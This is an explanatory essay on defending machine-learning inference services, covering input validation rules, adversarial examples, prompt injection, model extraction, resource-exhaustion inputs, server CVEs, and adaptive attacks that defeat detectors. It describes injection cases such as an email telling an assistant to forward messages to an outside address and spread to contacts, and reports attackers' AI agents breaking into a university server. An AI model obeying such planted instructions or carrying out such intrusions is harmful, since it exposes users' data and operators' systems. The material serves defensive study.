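# Input validation, encryption and access control around machine-learning inference services

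## What is an inference service, and how can an outsider manipulate its model?

An inference service is a server that runs a trained machine-learning model on inputs from clients and returns the model's outputs. Inference means using the model on new inputs after training, in which an algorithm fits the model's parameters to data. Social networks use such services to screen uploaded pictures, banks use them to flag suspicious payments, and most people who use a chatbot reach its language model through one. Because operators cannot trust everyone whose data reaches the service, they commonly use three kinds of protection, all older than machine learning. Input validation checks a request against fixed rules on type, shape, size, range and consistency. Encryption prevents others from reading the request in transit. Access control determines who may send requests and what the model may access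 while answering them.

Input validation, encryption and access control were developed for programs whose behaviour developers had written line by line. A trained model instead learns from examples to approximate the right answers, and outsiders can search for inputs on which the approximation fails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines terms for attacks on such models. Some of these attacks corrupt the training data before the model exists, but an inference service faces those that come once the model is finished and taking requests.

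One example of an inference service is an image classifier that a company rents out to label photographs as violent or harmless. Photo-sharing sites pay for access, send every picture their users upload to the company's API (the interface through which one program calls another), and get back a label with a confidence score. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building machine-learning systems, describes a similar case. Another example is an assistant built on a large language model. It answers questions about its user's email and documents, and it has tools to search the mailbox, open web pages and send messages.

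### From the client to the model and back

Suppose that someone uploads a holiday photograph to a photo-sharing site. The site, which is the client here, encrypts the picture together with its API key and sends both over the internet to the company's gateway. The gateway decrypts the request, checks the key and decides whether this customer may use this model. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the security guidance for Intel's open-source model server, recommends this arrangement, in which the model server sits behind a reverse proxy (a server that forwards traffic to and from another) that provides encryption and user authorisation. Ordinary encryption in transit ends at the gateway, so everything further along handles the picture unencrypted unless the operator uses one of the rarer schemes that protect data during computation.

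Next, a parser turns the bytes of the image file into an array of numbers, and preprocessing code resizes the array and scales its values to match the model's training data. Input validation belongs around these steps. The service can reject a file that is too large before parsing it, and afterwards it can reject an array with the wrong dimensions or with values outside the permitted range. NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture* describes another open-source inference server, in which each model has its own scheduler. The scheduler may group several requests into a batch before a backend runs the model on them. The service then sends the label and the score back to the client, again encrypted.

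A question to the assistant takes much the same route at first. The *Architecture Overview* for vLLM, a widely used language-model server, describes the steps. An API server process accepts the request, splits the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments that a language model works on) and loads any attached images. An engine process schedules the work, one worker process per graphics processor runs the model, and the server decodes the output tokens into text. NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* has a step named "Validate" directly after the request arrives, in the same front end that tokenizes the text.

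The two routes then diverge. The classifier's request ends with its answer, whereas the assistant's model may output a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox. The software around the model carries out the search and puts the result into the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply. An email that a stranger sent last week can therefore reach the model without passing the gateway as a request, so the stranger needs no API key. Access control can also be applied at the tool call, where permissions can limit which messages the assistant may open and to whom it may write.

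### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers usually classify harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access sensitive data. Integrity means that only authorised people can create or change data, and for a model it also means that the outputs others rely on are correct. Availability means that legitimate users get timely answers.

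All three goals apply to the classifier. *Security and Privacy* mentions the wish to keep a moderation model's inner workings secret, so that nobody can compose a call for violence that falls just beyond its decision boundary, the line in the space of possible inputs where the label changes. If a picture crafted this way gets through anyway, integrity has failed. An attacker who floods the service with uploads delays the moderation of everything else, so other people's violent pictures stay online longer. The assistant's access to a private mailbox makes confidentiality more important, and its power to send messages makes integrity more important. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for generative models, misuse, in which users get around the operator's restrictions on the model's outputs. Such attacks are called jailbreaks.

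### The attacks

The best-studied attack on classifiers is the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gives a wrong output. Let f be the classifier, x a photograph and y its true label. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

The double bars measure the size of the change, and e is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. Researchers often measure d by its largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 out of 255 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128, which a person will hardly notice. Another measure, the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets a few pixels change a great deal if the rest barely change. In a targeted attack the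 condition becomes f(x + d) = t, where t is a label the attacker chooses. For a classifier with only two labels, this is equivalent to the untargeted condition.

Researchers had shown by 2004 that spammers could evade simple spam filters this way. In 2013, according to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups independently found an efficient method that also worked on neural networks. It uses the gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each pixel would increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many steps and, after each one, brings the total change back within the budget if it has gone over.

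It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Security and Privacy* attributes essentially all the sophisticated attacks in the news to academics demonstrating feasibility. Attackers do evade models in practice, but by cruder means. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else. The formula covers these evasions poorly, since a mask is not a small change, so a layer that stopped every perturbation within the budget would still leave them possible.

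Language models have a different weakness. They receive instructions and data through the same channel, as one run of text, so an attacker can place text in the input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. This is called prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, the decades-old trick of typing database commands into a web form. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page, and the victim is often the user. For example, an email to the assistant's owner might contain an instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address. If it also contains an instruction to send the same email to everyone in the contact list, the injection spreads like a worm. Prompt injection can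 also affect a moderation system that uses a classifier, because the system may also pass any text in a picture to a language model. *Security and Privacy* gives the example of a violent poster with a line in small print that tells the model to ignore the rest and answer "no".

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an exact copy is impossible, but a copy that performs about as well on the task is enough for most purposes. Some attackers want to avoid paying for the original, while others want a copy they can use to prepare further attacks.

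Resource exhaustion attacks target a service's availability. In the familiar form, an attacker floods the service with requests from many hijacked machines. Models also take a lot of computation to run, so an attacker can do damage with fewer requests by choosing inputs that require an unusual amount of it. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks and note that they require no knowledge of the model's internals. Against a language model, a very short text can be enough, such as an injected instruction to carry out a long, looping task before answering.

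The remaining attacks are familiar from other servers. In one, an attacker exploits a programming error in the software that handles a request. For example, a specially prepared picture may trigger a bug in the image parser and run the attacker's code on the machine before the model computes anything. Such attacks typically use malformed files, but valid requests can also expose bugs. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents GRIEF, a program that repeatedly alters sets of simultaneous requests to language-model servers and checks for failures. It found vulnerabilities in several inference engines using otherwise valid requests. The failures studied include crashes, hangs and corruption of state that requests share. The paper describes its evidence as early.

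Finally, an attacker on the network between the client and the gateway can intercept or alter data in transit. The attacker could read the user's question to the assistant or replace the uploaded picture with another one.

### Where the attacker stands

Each of these attacks requires a particular kind of access. A student who uploads a picture to a website has very different access from an administrator in the data centre that hosts the model, so a protection against one may be irrelevant to the other.

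| Position | What the attacker can see or change | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Traffic between client and gateway | Reading or altering requests and answers |
| Anonymous outsider | Inputs that arrive through a public form or another company's site; sees little of the output | Evasion by trial and error, flooding, malformed files |
| Paying customer | Any number of inputs within the contract; sees labels, scores or full text | Model extraction, systematic search for adversarial examples, direct prompt injection |
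| Author of a document | Text or images that the model reads later; never contacts the service | Indirect prompt injection |
| Operator of the host | Memory, disk and software of the machine on which the model runs | Reading decrypted inputs, copying the model, changing outputs |

An attacker can move between these positions or combine them. An anonymous outsider becomes a customer by opening an account, and may get further than the operator intended if the server is badly configured. The developers of vLLM, for example, warn that its API key protects only some of the addresses on the server. An attacker can also copy the classifier as a customer, use the copy at home to prepare a picture, and upload that picture anonymously to a photo-sharing site. The operator of the host hardly needs to attack the model at all. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*,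 makes the general point that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from his position. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters, so the attacker can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, he sees only the model's outputs. Confidence scores help him considerably, because he can see from a drop from 0.97 to 0.93 that his last change worked in his favor, while a bare label stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary. Even with labels alone, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. In a grey-box attack, he has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

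In a transfer attack, an attacker who doesn't know the target model's internals trains a substitute, prepares adversarial examples on it with white-box methods, and sends them to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers trained a shadow copy of the model in Proofpoint's commercial email protection system and used what they learned from it to evade the real one. Papernot concludes that keeping a model secret provides limited security. An insider may leak it, the owner of a device that contains it may reverse-engineer the software, and anyone with query access may build a substitute. If a service runs a model with published parameters, every outsider has white-box knowledge without having to steal the model.

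Attackers may also know about a defence and design an attack to overcome it. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is the fair test of any defence meant to last. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history in the field of defences that seemed effective against weak attacks but were broken by stronger ones soon after publication.

### Why manipulation differs from a break-in

When a prepared image file takes over the parser, it exploits a bug that someone can find and patch. An adversarial example requires no such bug. The customer's key is genuine, the encryption is intact, the file is a valid image of the right size, and the model computes f(x + d) exactly as its parameters specify, but the answer is wrong. Similarly, the email that redirects the assistant is a well-formed message in an ordinary inbox. Vassilev and colleagues therefore separate attacks on the model from conventional attacks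 on the platform, which they leave to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

Papernot attributes the difference to how classifiers work. A typical classifier must choose one of the labels from its training, whatever input it receives. His example is an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. Given the records of a patient who is only short-sighted, it must still pick one of the three, because no process verifies inputs before they reach the model. He wrote that in 2018, and operators of language models now often put filters in front of them, but many of those filters are themselves models that attackers can also fool. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those for encryption, so the main evidence for most defences is that they have worked in tests.

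Still, *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) makes a reasonable case for securing the system around the model. It argues that a deployed model's learned tendencies cannot change without costly retraining, whereas the operator can fully observe the serving side and adjust it at will, using rate limits, filters and blocklists. The paper also claims that these measures work across types of model and attack, but its dataset comes from simulated campaigns against a serving platform, which is weak support for so broad a claim. The table of positions also gives some reason for doubt, since a blocklist of accounts cannot stop an attacker who has no account and reaches the model through an email. The value of validation, encryption and access control therefore depends on which attackers each one stops, and in which positions.

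## What can rule-based input validation stop?

Input validation works best against attacks that inference services share with other servers, such as malformed files, oversized requests and values the code was not written to handle. A rule takes little compute to run and gives the same result for the same request, whatever the model has learned. Because rules are fixed, they only reject inputs that someone described in advance.

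### The checks in order

Every check needs some code to run before it, and an attacker can aim at that code. Operators therefore put the simplest checks first.

Before parsing a request, the server checks its size. It compares the stated length with a maximum. Because a client can state a false length, it also counts the bytes as they arrive and stops reading at the limit. Without this check, a single upload can fill the machine's memory. Compressed data needs another limit, on its expanded size. The header of a small image file may list dimensions of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, and at three bytes per pixel the decoded image would take up 7.5 gigabytes. The service can read the header and reject the image without decoding it.

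Decompression is also a risk. AWS's *Latest Bulletins* (2026), the security notices of Amazon's cloud division, lists an October 2026 flaw in a library that unpacks data in the Brotli format. Outsiders could use the flaw to run code in affected applications or read their memory. A rule that checks the unpacked data would not have prevented this, because the attack happens during unpacking.

The service next checks a file's content, not its name, to decide whether it is one of the few permitted types, and checks that text is valid in the expected encoding. This keeps unexpected data away from parsers that cannot handle it. A parser also needs a limit on nesting (lists inside lists), because a small file can be nested deeply enough to crash it. AWS fixed such a flaw in version 0.15.0 of its Python reader for the Ion data format. In some formats, even a well-formed file is dangerous, because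 loading it can run commands stored inside. Before version 0.17.0, GluonTS, an Amazon library for forecasting models, could run an attacker's commands while loading a model directory the attacker had prepared.

A schema lists the fields that a request must contain and the type of each one. Checking requests against it prevents the service from filling a missing field with a misleading default or treating the text "no" as a number. A strict schema also rejects fields it does not list. Otherwise, a client might supply a value that the service is supposed to compute.

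For images and other numerical inputs, the service then checks the shape of the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. An image classifier might expect 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. If every value takes four bytes, the data must be exactly

224 × 224 × 3 × 4 = 602,112 bytes

long. If the stated shape requires more data than the client sent, careless code may carry on reading into whatever lies next in memory, which can be another customer's request. If the shape is wrong but the length happens to fit, the model may crash or compute nonsense.

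Range checks reject impossible values, such as a negative age. They must also handle two special values, infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero). Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects an income below 0 or above 10 million lets NaN through, but a rule that accepts only an income between 0 and 10 million stops it. NaN also spreads through later calculations. If a loan applicant's score becomes NaN, a program that refuses loans with scores below 600 will not refuse that loan.

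Language models also need a token limit. A request that exceeds the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, may fail or lose part of its text. A character limit is a poor substitute because a common English word may be a single token, while a random string of the same length takes several.

The last check compares fields with each other. The start and end dates in an employment record may each be valid even if the end date comes first. A prompt may refer to three attached images when the client has sent only two. Programmers tend to assume that such fields agree, so a mismatch can cause anything from a wrong score to a crash.

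### A rule set for a loan-scoring service

Suppose that a broker's website sends loan applications to a lender's scoring service. The service could apply these rules, in this order:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Size | The request is at most 4,096 bytes long |
| 2. Format | It is valid UTF-8 text and valid JSON (a common text format for structured data), with no field name repeated |
| 3. Schema | It has exactly the nine fields shown below, all numbers; age, term and account counts are whole numbers |
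| 4. Shape | The array built from it has one row and nine columns |
| 5. Range | All values are finite; age 18 to 100; income 0 to 10,000,000; years employed 0 to 80; loan 1,000 to 50,000; yearly rate 0.01 to 0.36; term 36 or 60 months; instalment above 0; account counts 0 to 200 |
| 6. Consistency | Open accounts do not exceed total accounts; years employed do not exceed age minus 16; the instalment matches the loan, rate and term to within 1 |

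For the instalment, rule 6 uses the standard formula for a loan with equal monthly payments,

M = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where P is the amount of the loan, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. The following request passes:

```
{"age": 34, "annual_income": 48000, "years_employed": 9,
 "loan_amount": 12000, "annual_rate": 0.12, "term_months": 36,
 "monthly_instalment": 398.57, "open_accounts": 4, "total_accounts": 11}
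```

At 12% a year, the monthly rate is 0.01, and the formula gives 398.57. Each invalid request below differs from this one in one way.

| Change | Rule that rejects it | Possible result without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The income is 1e999 | 5 | The number is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so many parsers turn it into infinity, and the score becomes meaningless |
| An extra field gives a credit grade of "A" | 3 | The client's grade may replace the one that the lender calculates |
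| The instalment is 250 | 6 | The loan looks far more affordable than it is |

The type check is not enough to stop the first of these, because 1e999 is a valid JSON number. The false instalment would also pass a range check, because 250 is well within any sensible range. Only the other fields show that it is wrong.

An applicant who reports an income of 58,000 instead of his actual 48,000 passes all six rules. The rules only check that a record is possible, so the lender needs payslips or a credit bureau to verify it.

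### What missing checks cost

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, lacked one of these checks on the model files it accepts from users. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the notice from the security company that discovered the flaw, explains that a file could specify a far larger size for a tensor than the data it contained, which made Ollama read past the end of the data while converting the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the leaked memory might include API keys, system prompts and the conversations of other people using the server at the time.

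The missing check was the multiplication described above for images. According to Cyera, the fix compares the number of elements in each tensor with the actual size of the buffer before conversion starts. Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents reads past the end of a buffer, but The Hacker News reports that the developers used a package that bypasses this protection. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers on the public internet. The software requires no login by default, so anyone who could reach one of these servers could send it a file.

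File names and paths have caused trouble more often. A model archive is a bundle of files, each with a path for where the server should unpack it. If the server does not check that every path stays inside the intended folder, an archive can overwrite files elsewhere, including programs that the server will later run. AWS disclosed this flaw in its Multi Model Server as CVE-2026-115812. A second flaw, CVE-2026-115813, could make the server's management interface send requests to unintended network addresses when it downloaded a model. Both flaws affect every released version. AWS had already retired the software and made its code repository read-only in November 2025, so operators who still use it should probably replace it.

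Two other development teams left out the same well-known check. OSV's *TorchServe ZipSlip* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the problem in TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models. The developers fixed it by validating the paths in an archive before extracting anything. GCVE's *Path traversal issue in Deep Java Library* (2025) describes the same problem in another AWS machine-learning library, in versions before 0.31.1.

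In September 2026, attackers used a flaw of this kind against a university. MONAI Label, an open-source application for model-assisted labelling of medical images, did not stop an uploaded file's name from pointing outside the intended folder. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* recounts Amazon's investigation. The attackers had given AI agents a list of university addresses and told them to gain control of the machines. About 11 minutes after the agents began mapping the application's API, they could write files anywhere on the server, and in a later session they gained the highest level of control over it. The same agents failed elsewhere, including on a university's GPU server, where they tried more than 30,000 login combinations.

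*AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the developers released a corrected version on 22 November, more than ten weeks after the campaign began. They also advised operators to run the server as an unprivileged user with limited write permissions, which reduces the damage if a path check fails. By 24 November the flaw was on a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US agencies had been told to patch it. One case can't establish how fast such attacks usually are, but it suggests that operators shouldn't count on an obscure missing check staying unnoticed.

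The flaws in vLLM mostly concern tensors that clients send with their requests. Some clients send embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens or images, instead of text. In CVE-2025-62372, vLLM checked the number of dimensions in such a tensor but not the size of each one, so a tensor with the wrong sizes crashed the engine (OSV, 2026). As a stopgap, the developers suggested turning off all inputs except text, but conceded that this defeats the purpose of a model that handles images.

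Another vLLM flaw took two attempts to fix. It involved sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. vLLM did not check that the positions were non-negative and inside the tensor. OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) describes how the first fix only disabled embedding inputs by default, so servers that re-enabled them were still vulnerable. PyTorch, the library vLLM uses for tensors, can perform the check but leaves it off by default to save time. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.13.0 as lacking the validation.

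Sometimes the missing rule depends on which model receives the request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a request containing only embeddings that shut down the entire vLLM server if the model used M-RoPE, a position-encoding method. Such requests are legitimate for other models, so a schema shared by all of them would have let this one through. Like the crashes that GRIEF found with valid requests, this is hard to prevent with rules written in advance, because someone first has to discover that the combination is dangerous.

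*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the security company Wiz in August 2025, describes a comparable flaw in NVIDIA's Triton inference server. It was one of a chain of flaws in the part of the server that runs models written in Python. Triton can exchange data with clients through named regions of shared memory, but it did not check whether a region named by a client belonged to that client or to the server's own internals. A name could have the right type, length and characters and still refer to memory the client should not have been able to access.

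Developers also get rules wrong by listing what to forbid instead of what to allow. Amazon's AgentCore toolkit for building AI agents includes a function that installs software packages by name. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the function rejected names containing certain characters, but the list was incomplete, so a crafted name could run a command. AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust bypassed that rule using a legitimate part of package-name syntax, and AWS had to fix the function again. AWS now advises customers not to pass it untrusted or model-generated names. This matters particularly for agents, since the name may come from a document the model has just read.

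### Inputs built to consume computation

Format checks do little against energy-latency attacks, whose requests can be well formed. A shape check does limit the computation for an image classifier with a fixed input shape, since the classifier does nearly the same amount of work for every picture. A language model's computation, however, depends on the number of tokens it reads and writes. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, a step called attention compares each token with those before it. For n tokens, this takes about n²/2 comparisons in each of the model's attention units, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

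Shumailov, Zhao, Bates and colleagues (2021) used the term "sponge examples" for inputs designed to maximise a model's energy use and response time. They searched for such inputs, for instance unusual strings that break into many tokens or lead to long outputs. On language models, these inputs often increased both 30-fold. The effect was weaker on image models. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, the response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The strings did not need to be unusually long, so a character limit alone would not reliably have caught them.

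Limits on input and output tokens cap the computation a single request can use. If a service accepts at most 8,000 tokens and generates at most 1,000, a request needs no more than about 9,000²/2, or roughly 40 million, comparisons per attention head, whatever its content. The operator can then plan for that worst case instead of the average. However, a limit low enough to keep the computation small for every request would turn away some legitimate users with long documents.

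A time limit catches computationally heavy requests that the token limits miss, but only if the server stops the computation when time runs out. If it only closes the connection, the client sees an error while the graphics processor keeps working. Agents need further limits because an injected instruction can keep them looping. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends per-agent and per-session caps on tool calls, outgoing API calls and steps, with a clean stop and an alert when an agent reaches a cap. An attacker can still send many requests that each stay just below these limits.

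### Forged records that must obey the rules

Rules can restrict an attacker more on tabular data, meaning records with named columns such as the loan application, than on images. Any array of pixel values between 0 and 255 is a valid image, so an attacker can change each pixel independently, whereas the columns in a table depend on each other. These dependencies, called domain constraints, make adversarial examples harder to find. The altered record x + d must still cause the model to make an error while staying within the perturbation budget, but it must also lie in C, the set of records that satisfy every constraint. The attacker may also be unable to change some columns, such as the number of earlier bankruptcies in a credit bureau's files.

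Attacks designed for images often produce inputs that break the constraints real data must satisfy. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy, Gubri and colleagues (2020) tried existing attacks on a real system at a major bank. The attacks produced many records that fooled the model, but every one broke a constraint and could not have occurred in practice. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak, Pauley and colleagues (2021) learned constraints from network-intrusion and phishing data, then checked the output of well-known attacks against them. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples violated a constraint, and enforcing the constraints raised the models' accuracy by up to 34%.

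Rule 6 of the loan service is a strong defence only against attacks that, like these, ignore the constraints. An attacker who knows the constraints can lower the amount of the loan and recalculate the instalment to match. Ghamizi and colleagues wrote an attack that searched for records that fooled the bank's model and obeyed its rules, while making the requested overdraft as large as possible. It found thousands. After the researchers retrained the model on these records, their attack failed. That is encouraging, but the improvement came from changing the model, not from the rules.

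Simonetto, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) generalised the approach in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. One of their two attacks follows the gradient, as projected gradient descent does, but subtracts a penalty for every broken constraint. For the rule that open accounts may not exceed total accounts, a suitable penalty is

max(0, open accounts − total accounts),

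which is zero for a permissible record and grows as the violation gets worse. The other attack is a genetic search. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and changes them at random, and retains those that do best on three goals at once: a wrong answer from the model, a small change, and no broken constraints. Across four domains, these attacks succeeded in up to 100% of attempts, in settings where earlier methods had failed to produce a single permissible example.

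Later work by the same group shows that constraints can easily make a model look safer than it is. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy combined an improved gradient attack with the genetic search and tested the combination on five model designs in four use cases. It outperformed all earlier attacks in 17 of the 20 settings. In the most extreme case, it reduced the model's accuracy by 96.1 percentage points more than the gradient attack alone. Anyone who tested that model only with the gradient attack would have concluded that the constraints protected it almost completely. The group's *TabularBench* (2024) therefore uses the combined attack as its standard test on more than 200 models from finance, healthcare and security.

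An attacker probably needs little freedom to change the input. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, Papernot, Weisman and colleagues (2020) built attacks that respected the constraints of network-intrusion data and caused misclassification rates above 95%, comparable to those on images. They could still produce adversarial examples when allowed to change only five randomly chosen features. In the 2021 paper, however, many of the same researchers concluded that constraints make valid examples far harder to generate. Both findings can be true, since an attack may take much more effort to construct and still succeed most of the time.

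These success rates could be too high or too low for a real lender. An ordinary applicant lacks the white-box knowledge that gradient attacks require. But the perturbation budget restricts the attacker more in the test than it would in practice, because a lender never sees the honest version of a forged application, so the forger can claim any income within the permitted range.

Simonetto and colleagues also added constraints deliberately, by giving the model extra columns calculated from the existing ones in ways that are hard for an attacker's search to satisfy. They found this about as effective as retraining on adversarial examples. For some columns, a lender can more simply stop accepting values from the applicant. If the service fetches the account counts from a credit bureau and calculates the instalment itself, the applicant can no longer forge either one directly, though he can still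 lie about his income unless the lender checks it, for example by asking for a payslip.

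## Why do inputs that pass every rule still fool the model?

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph within a perturbation budget of 8. A colour value of 100 ends up between 92 and 108. It is still a whole number from 0 to 255, so it passes the type and range checks. The picture still has the right number of pixels, so it passes the shape check too. Values near the end of the scale also pass, because the attack keeps them in range, raising a value of 250 to 255 at most.

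### Why no format rule can tell the difference

To stop this attack, a rule would have to reject the altered picture and accept the original. But ordinary photographs vary by as much as the attacker's change, because camera noise, compression and resizing can each shift a colour value by several steps. The service would need the original to measure the attacker's change, and it receives only the altered picture.

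The rules also permit an enormous number of pictures. An image for the 224 by 224 classifier has 150,528 colour values. If they all lie between 8 and 247 in the original, each can take 17 values within the budget, so there are 17^150,528 valid pictures, a number with about 185,000 digits. A typical classifier gives most of them the same label as the original, but the attacker needs only one that gets a different label.

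Such a picture usually exists because small changes can add up. Suppose that a very simple model multiplies every colour value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and labels the picture violent if the total is above zero. Random changes of up to 8 mostly cancel out, and they typically move the total by about 2. An attacker who lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one moves the total by

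150,528 × 8 × 0.001 ≈ 1,204.

Both sets of changes have the same maximum size, but they differ in how well they line up with the model's weights, which cannot be measured by a rule that checks only the picture. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave like one when the input changes only slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that the fast gradient sign method began as a demonstration of this behavior.

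In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on commercial moderation services. They chose ten explicit pictures that two nudity detectors had flagged with average confidence of 99.5% and 98.4%. Using only publicly available models, they made 100 altered versions that resembled toys to those models. Neither detector flagged the altered pictures, and both labelled them neutral with over 90% average confidence. Three image generators that had refused to edit any of the originals accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered ones, depending on the generator and the kind of toy.

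The test used only ten hand-picked pictures, and the researchers concede that an attentive person may notice the changes at high resolution. Pictures with prominent text were also harder to disguise and needed a budget of 32 instead of 8. Even so, the attackers knew nothing about the services' models and used a technique from 2016.

### Statistical checks for unusual inputs

If adversarial examples are unusual in some measurable way, a detector could find them without a rule for each one. Most detectors compute a suspicion score for every input and reject those that score above a threshold. The operator sets the threshold using clean data. If the threshold is just above the scores of 95% of clean pictures, the detector rejects about 5% of clean pictures.

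Out-of-distribution scores measure how far an input departs from the model's training data. The simplest one uses the classifier's confidence and treats a low value as suspicious. An energy score combines the model's raw outputs for all the labels instead of using only the highest. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal values for an input lie from the average for its predicted label, relative to their usual spread. For example, if one internal value averages 10 for harmless pictures with a standard deviation of 2, a picture with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that an attacker can keep the model's confidence high while changing its answer, and that distance scores often perform worse on deeper networks and complex data.

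Feature squeezing, which *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) traces to work by Xu and colleagues in 2018, compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying the input. One way to simplify a picture is to round its 256 levels per colour to 16. The values from 96 to 111 then become a single level, so rounding erases an attacker's change from 100 to 108. However, it enlarges a change from 100 to 92, because 92 falls into the level below. If the model's score for "harmless" is 0.97 before rounding and 0.95 after it, the picture is probably clean, whereas a drop from 0.93 to 0.20 suggests that the answer depended on fine details. *KoALA* (2025) uses a related idea and flags an input when two ways of classifying it disagree.

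A third approach is to train a detector on clean and adversarial examples. The detector may be a separate network, or the classifier itself with an extra "adversarial" label. Some detectors use the classifier's internal values instead of the picture. Detectors can become very good at recognising the attacks in their training data, but *KoALA* warns that they can do worse against new ones.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

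A lower threshold catches more attacks and rejects more honest customers. How bad this trade is depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Let p be the base rate, c the share of attacks that the detector catches, and a the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)a).

Suppose the moderation service receives a million pictures a day, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector performs like the one in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). On small colour photographs, that detector caught 38.8% of the attacks that targeted it at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 21.5% at 1%.

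| Per day | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 39 | 22 |
| Attacks missed | 61 | 78 |
| Clean pictures flagged | 49,995 | 9,999 |
| Flagged pictures for each attack caught | about 1,290 | about 465 |
| Staff time at 30 seconds per flagged picture | 417 hours | 84 hours |

At the lower threshold, reviewing the flagged pictures takes more than 50 full-time employees, who together find 39 attacks a day. If the service blocks flagged pictures automatically, it rejects almost 50,000 clean pictures. Even a better detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

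A much larger share of alarms is real when attacks are common. If one in ten inputs is an attack, 46% of the alarms at the 5% setting are real. An operator might therefore apply the detector only to uploads that are already suspicious, such as those from an account with earlier violations.

The attacks that a defence misses also matter, because an attacker can try again. Zhang and colleagues note that even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker could still prepare several variants and test them privately first. If each variant had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 of them would give the attacker a better than even chance that at least one would work.

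### How adaptive attacks changed the results

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but not its parameters. For the fully informed attacker, they used a search that minimises

‖d‖² + c × (M(x + d) + D(x + d)).

Here d is the change to the picture x, and c sets the weight of two penalties, M and D, against the size of that change. M applies until the model gives the wrong label, and D applies until the detector accepts the picture. The detector is therefore one more condition for the attack to satisfy.

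All ten detectors failed. One of them, a classifier with an extra label for adversarial examples, recognised 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the picture grew by only about 10%. Even without the detector's parameters, an attacker could succeed 98% of the time by preparing the attack on a copy trained with different data.

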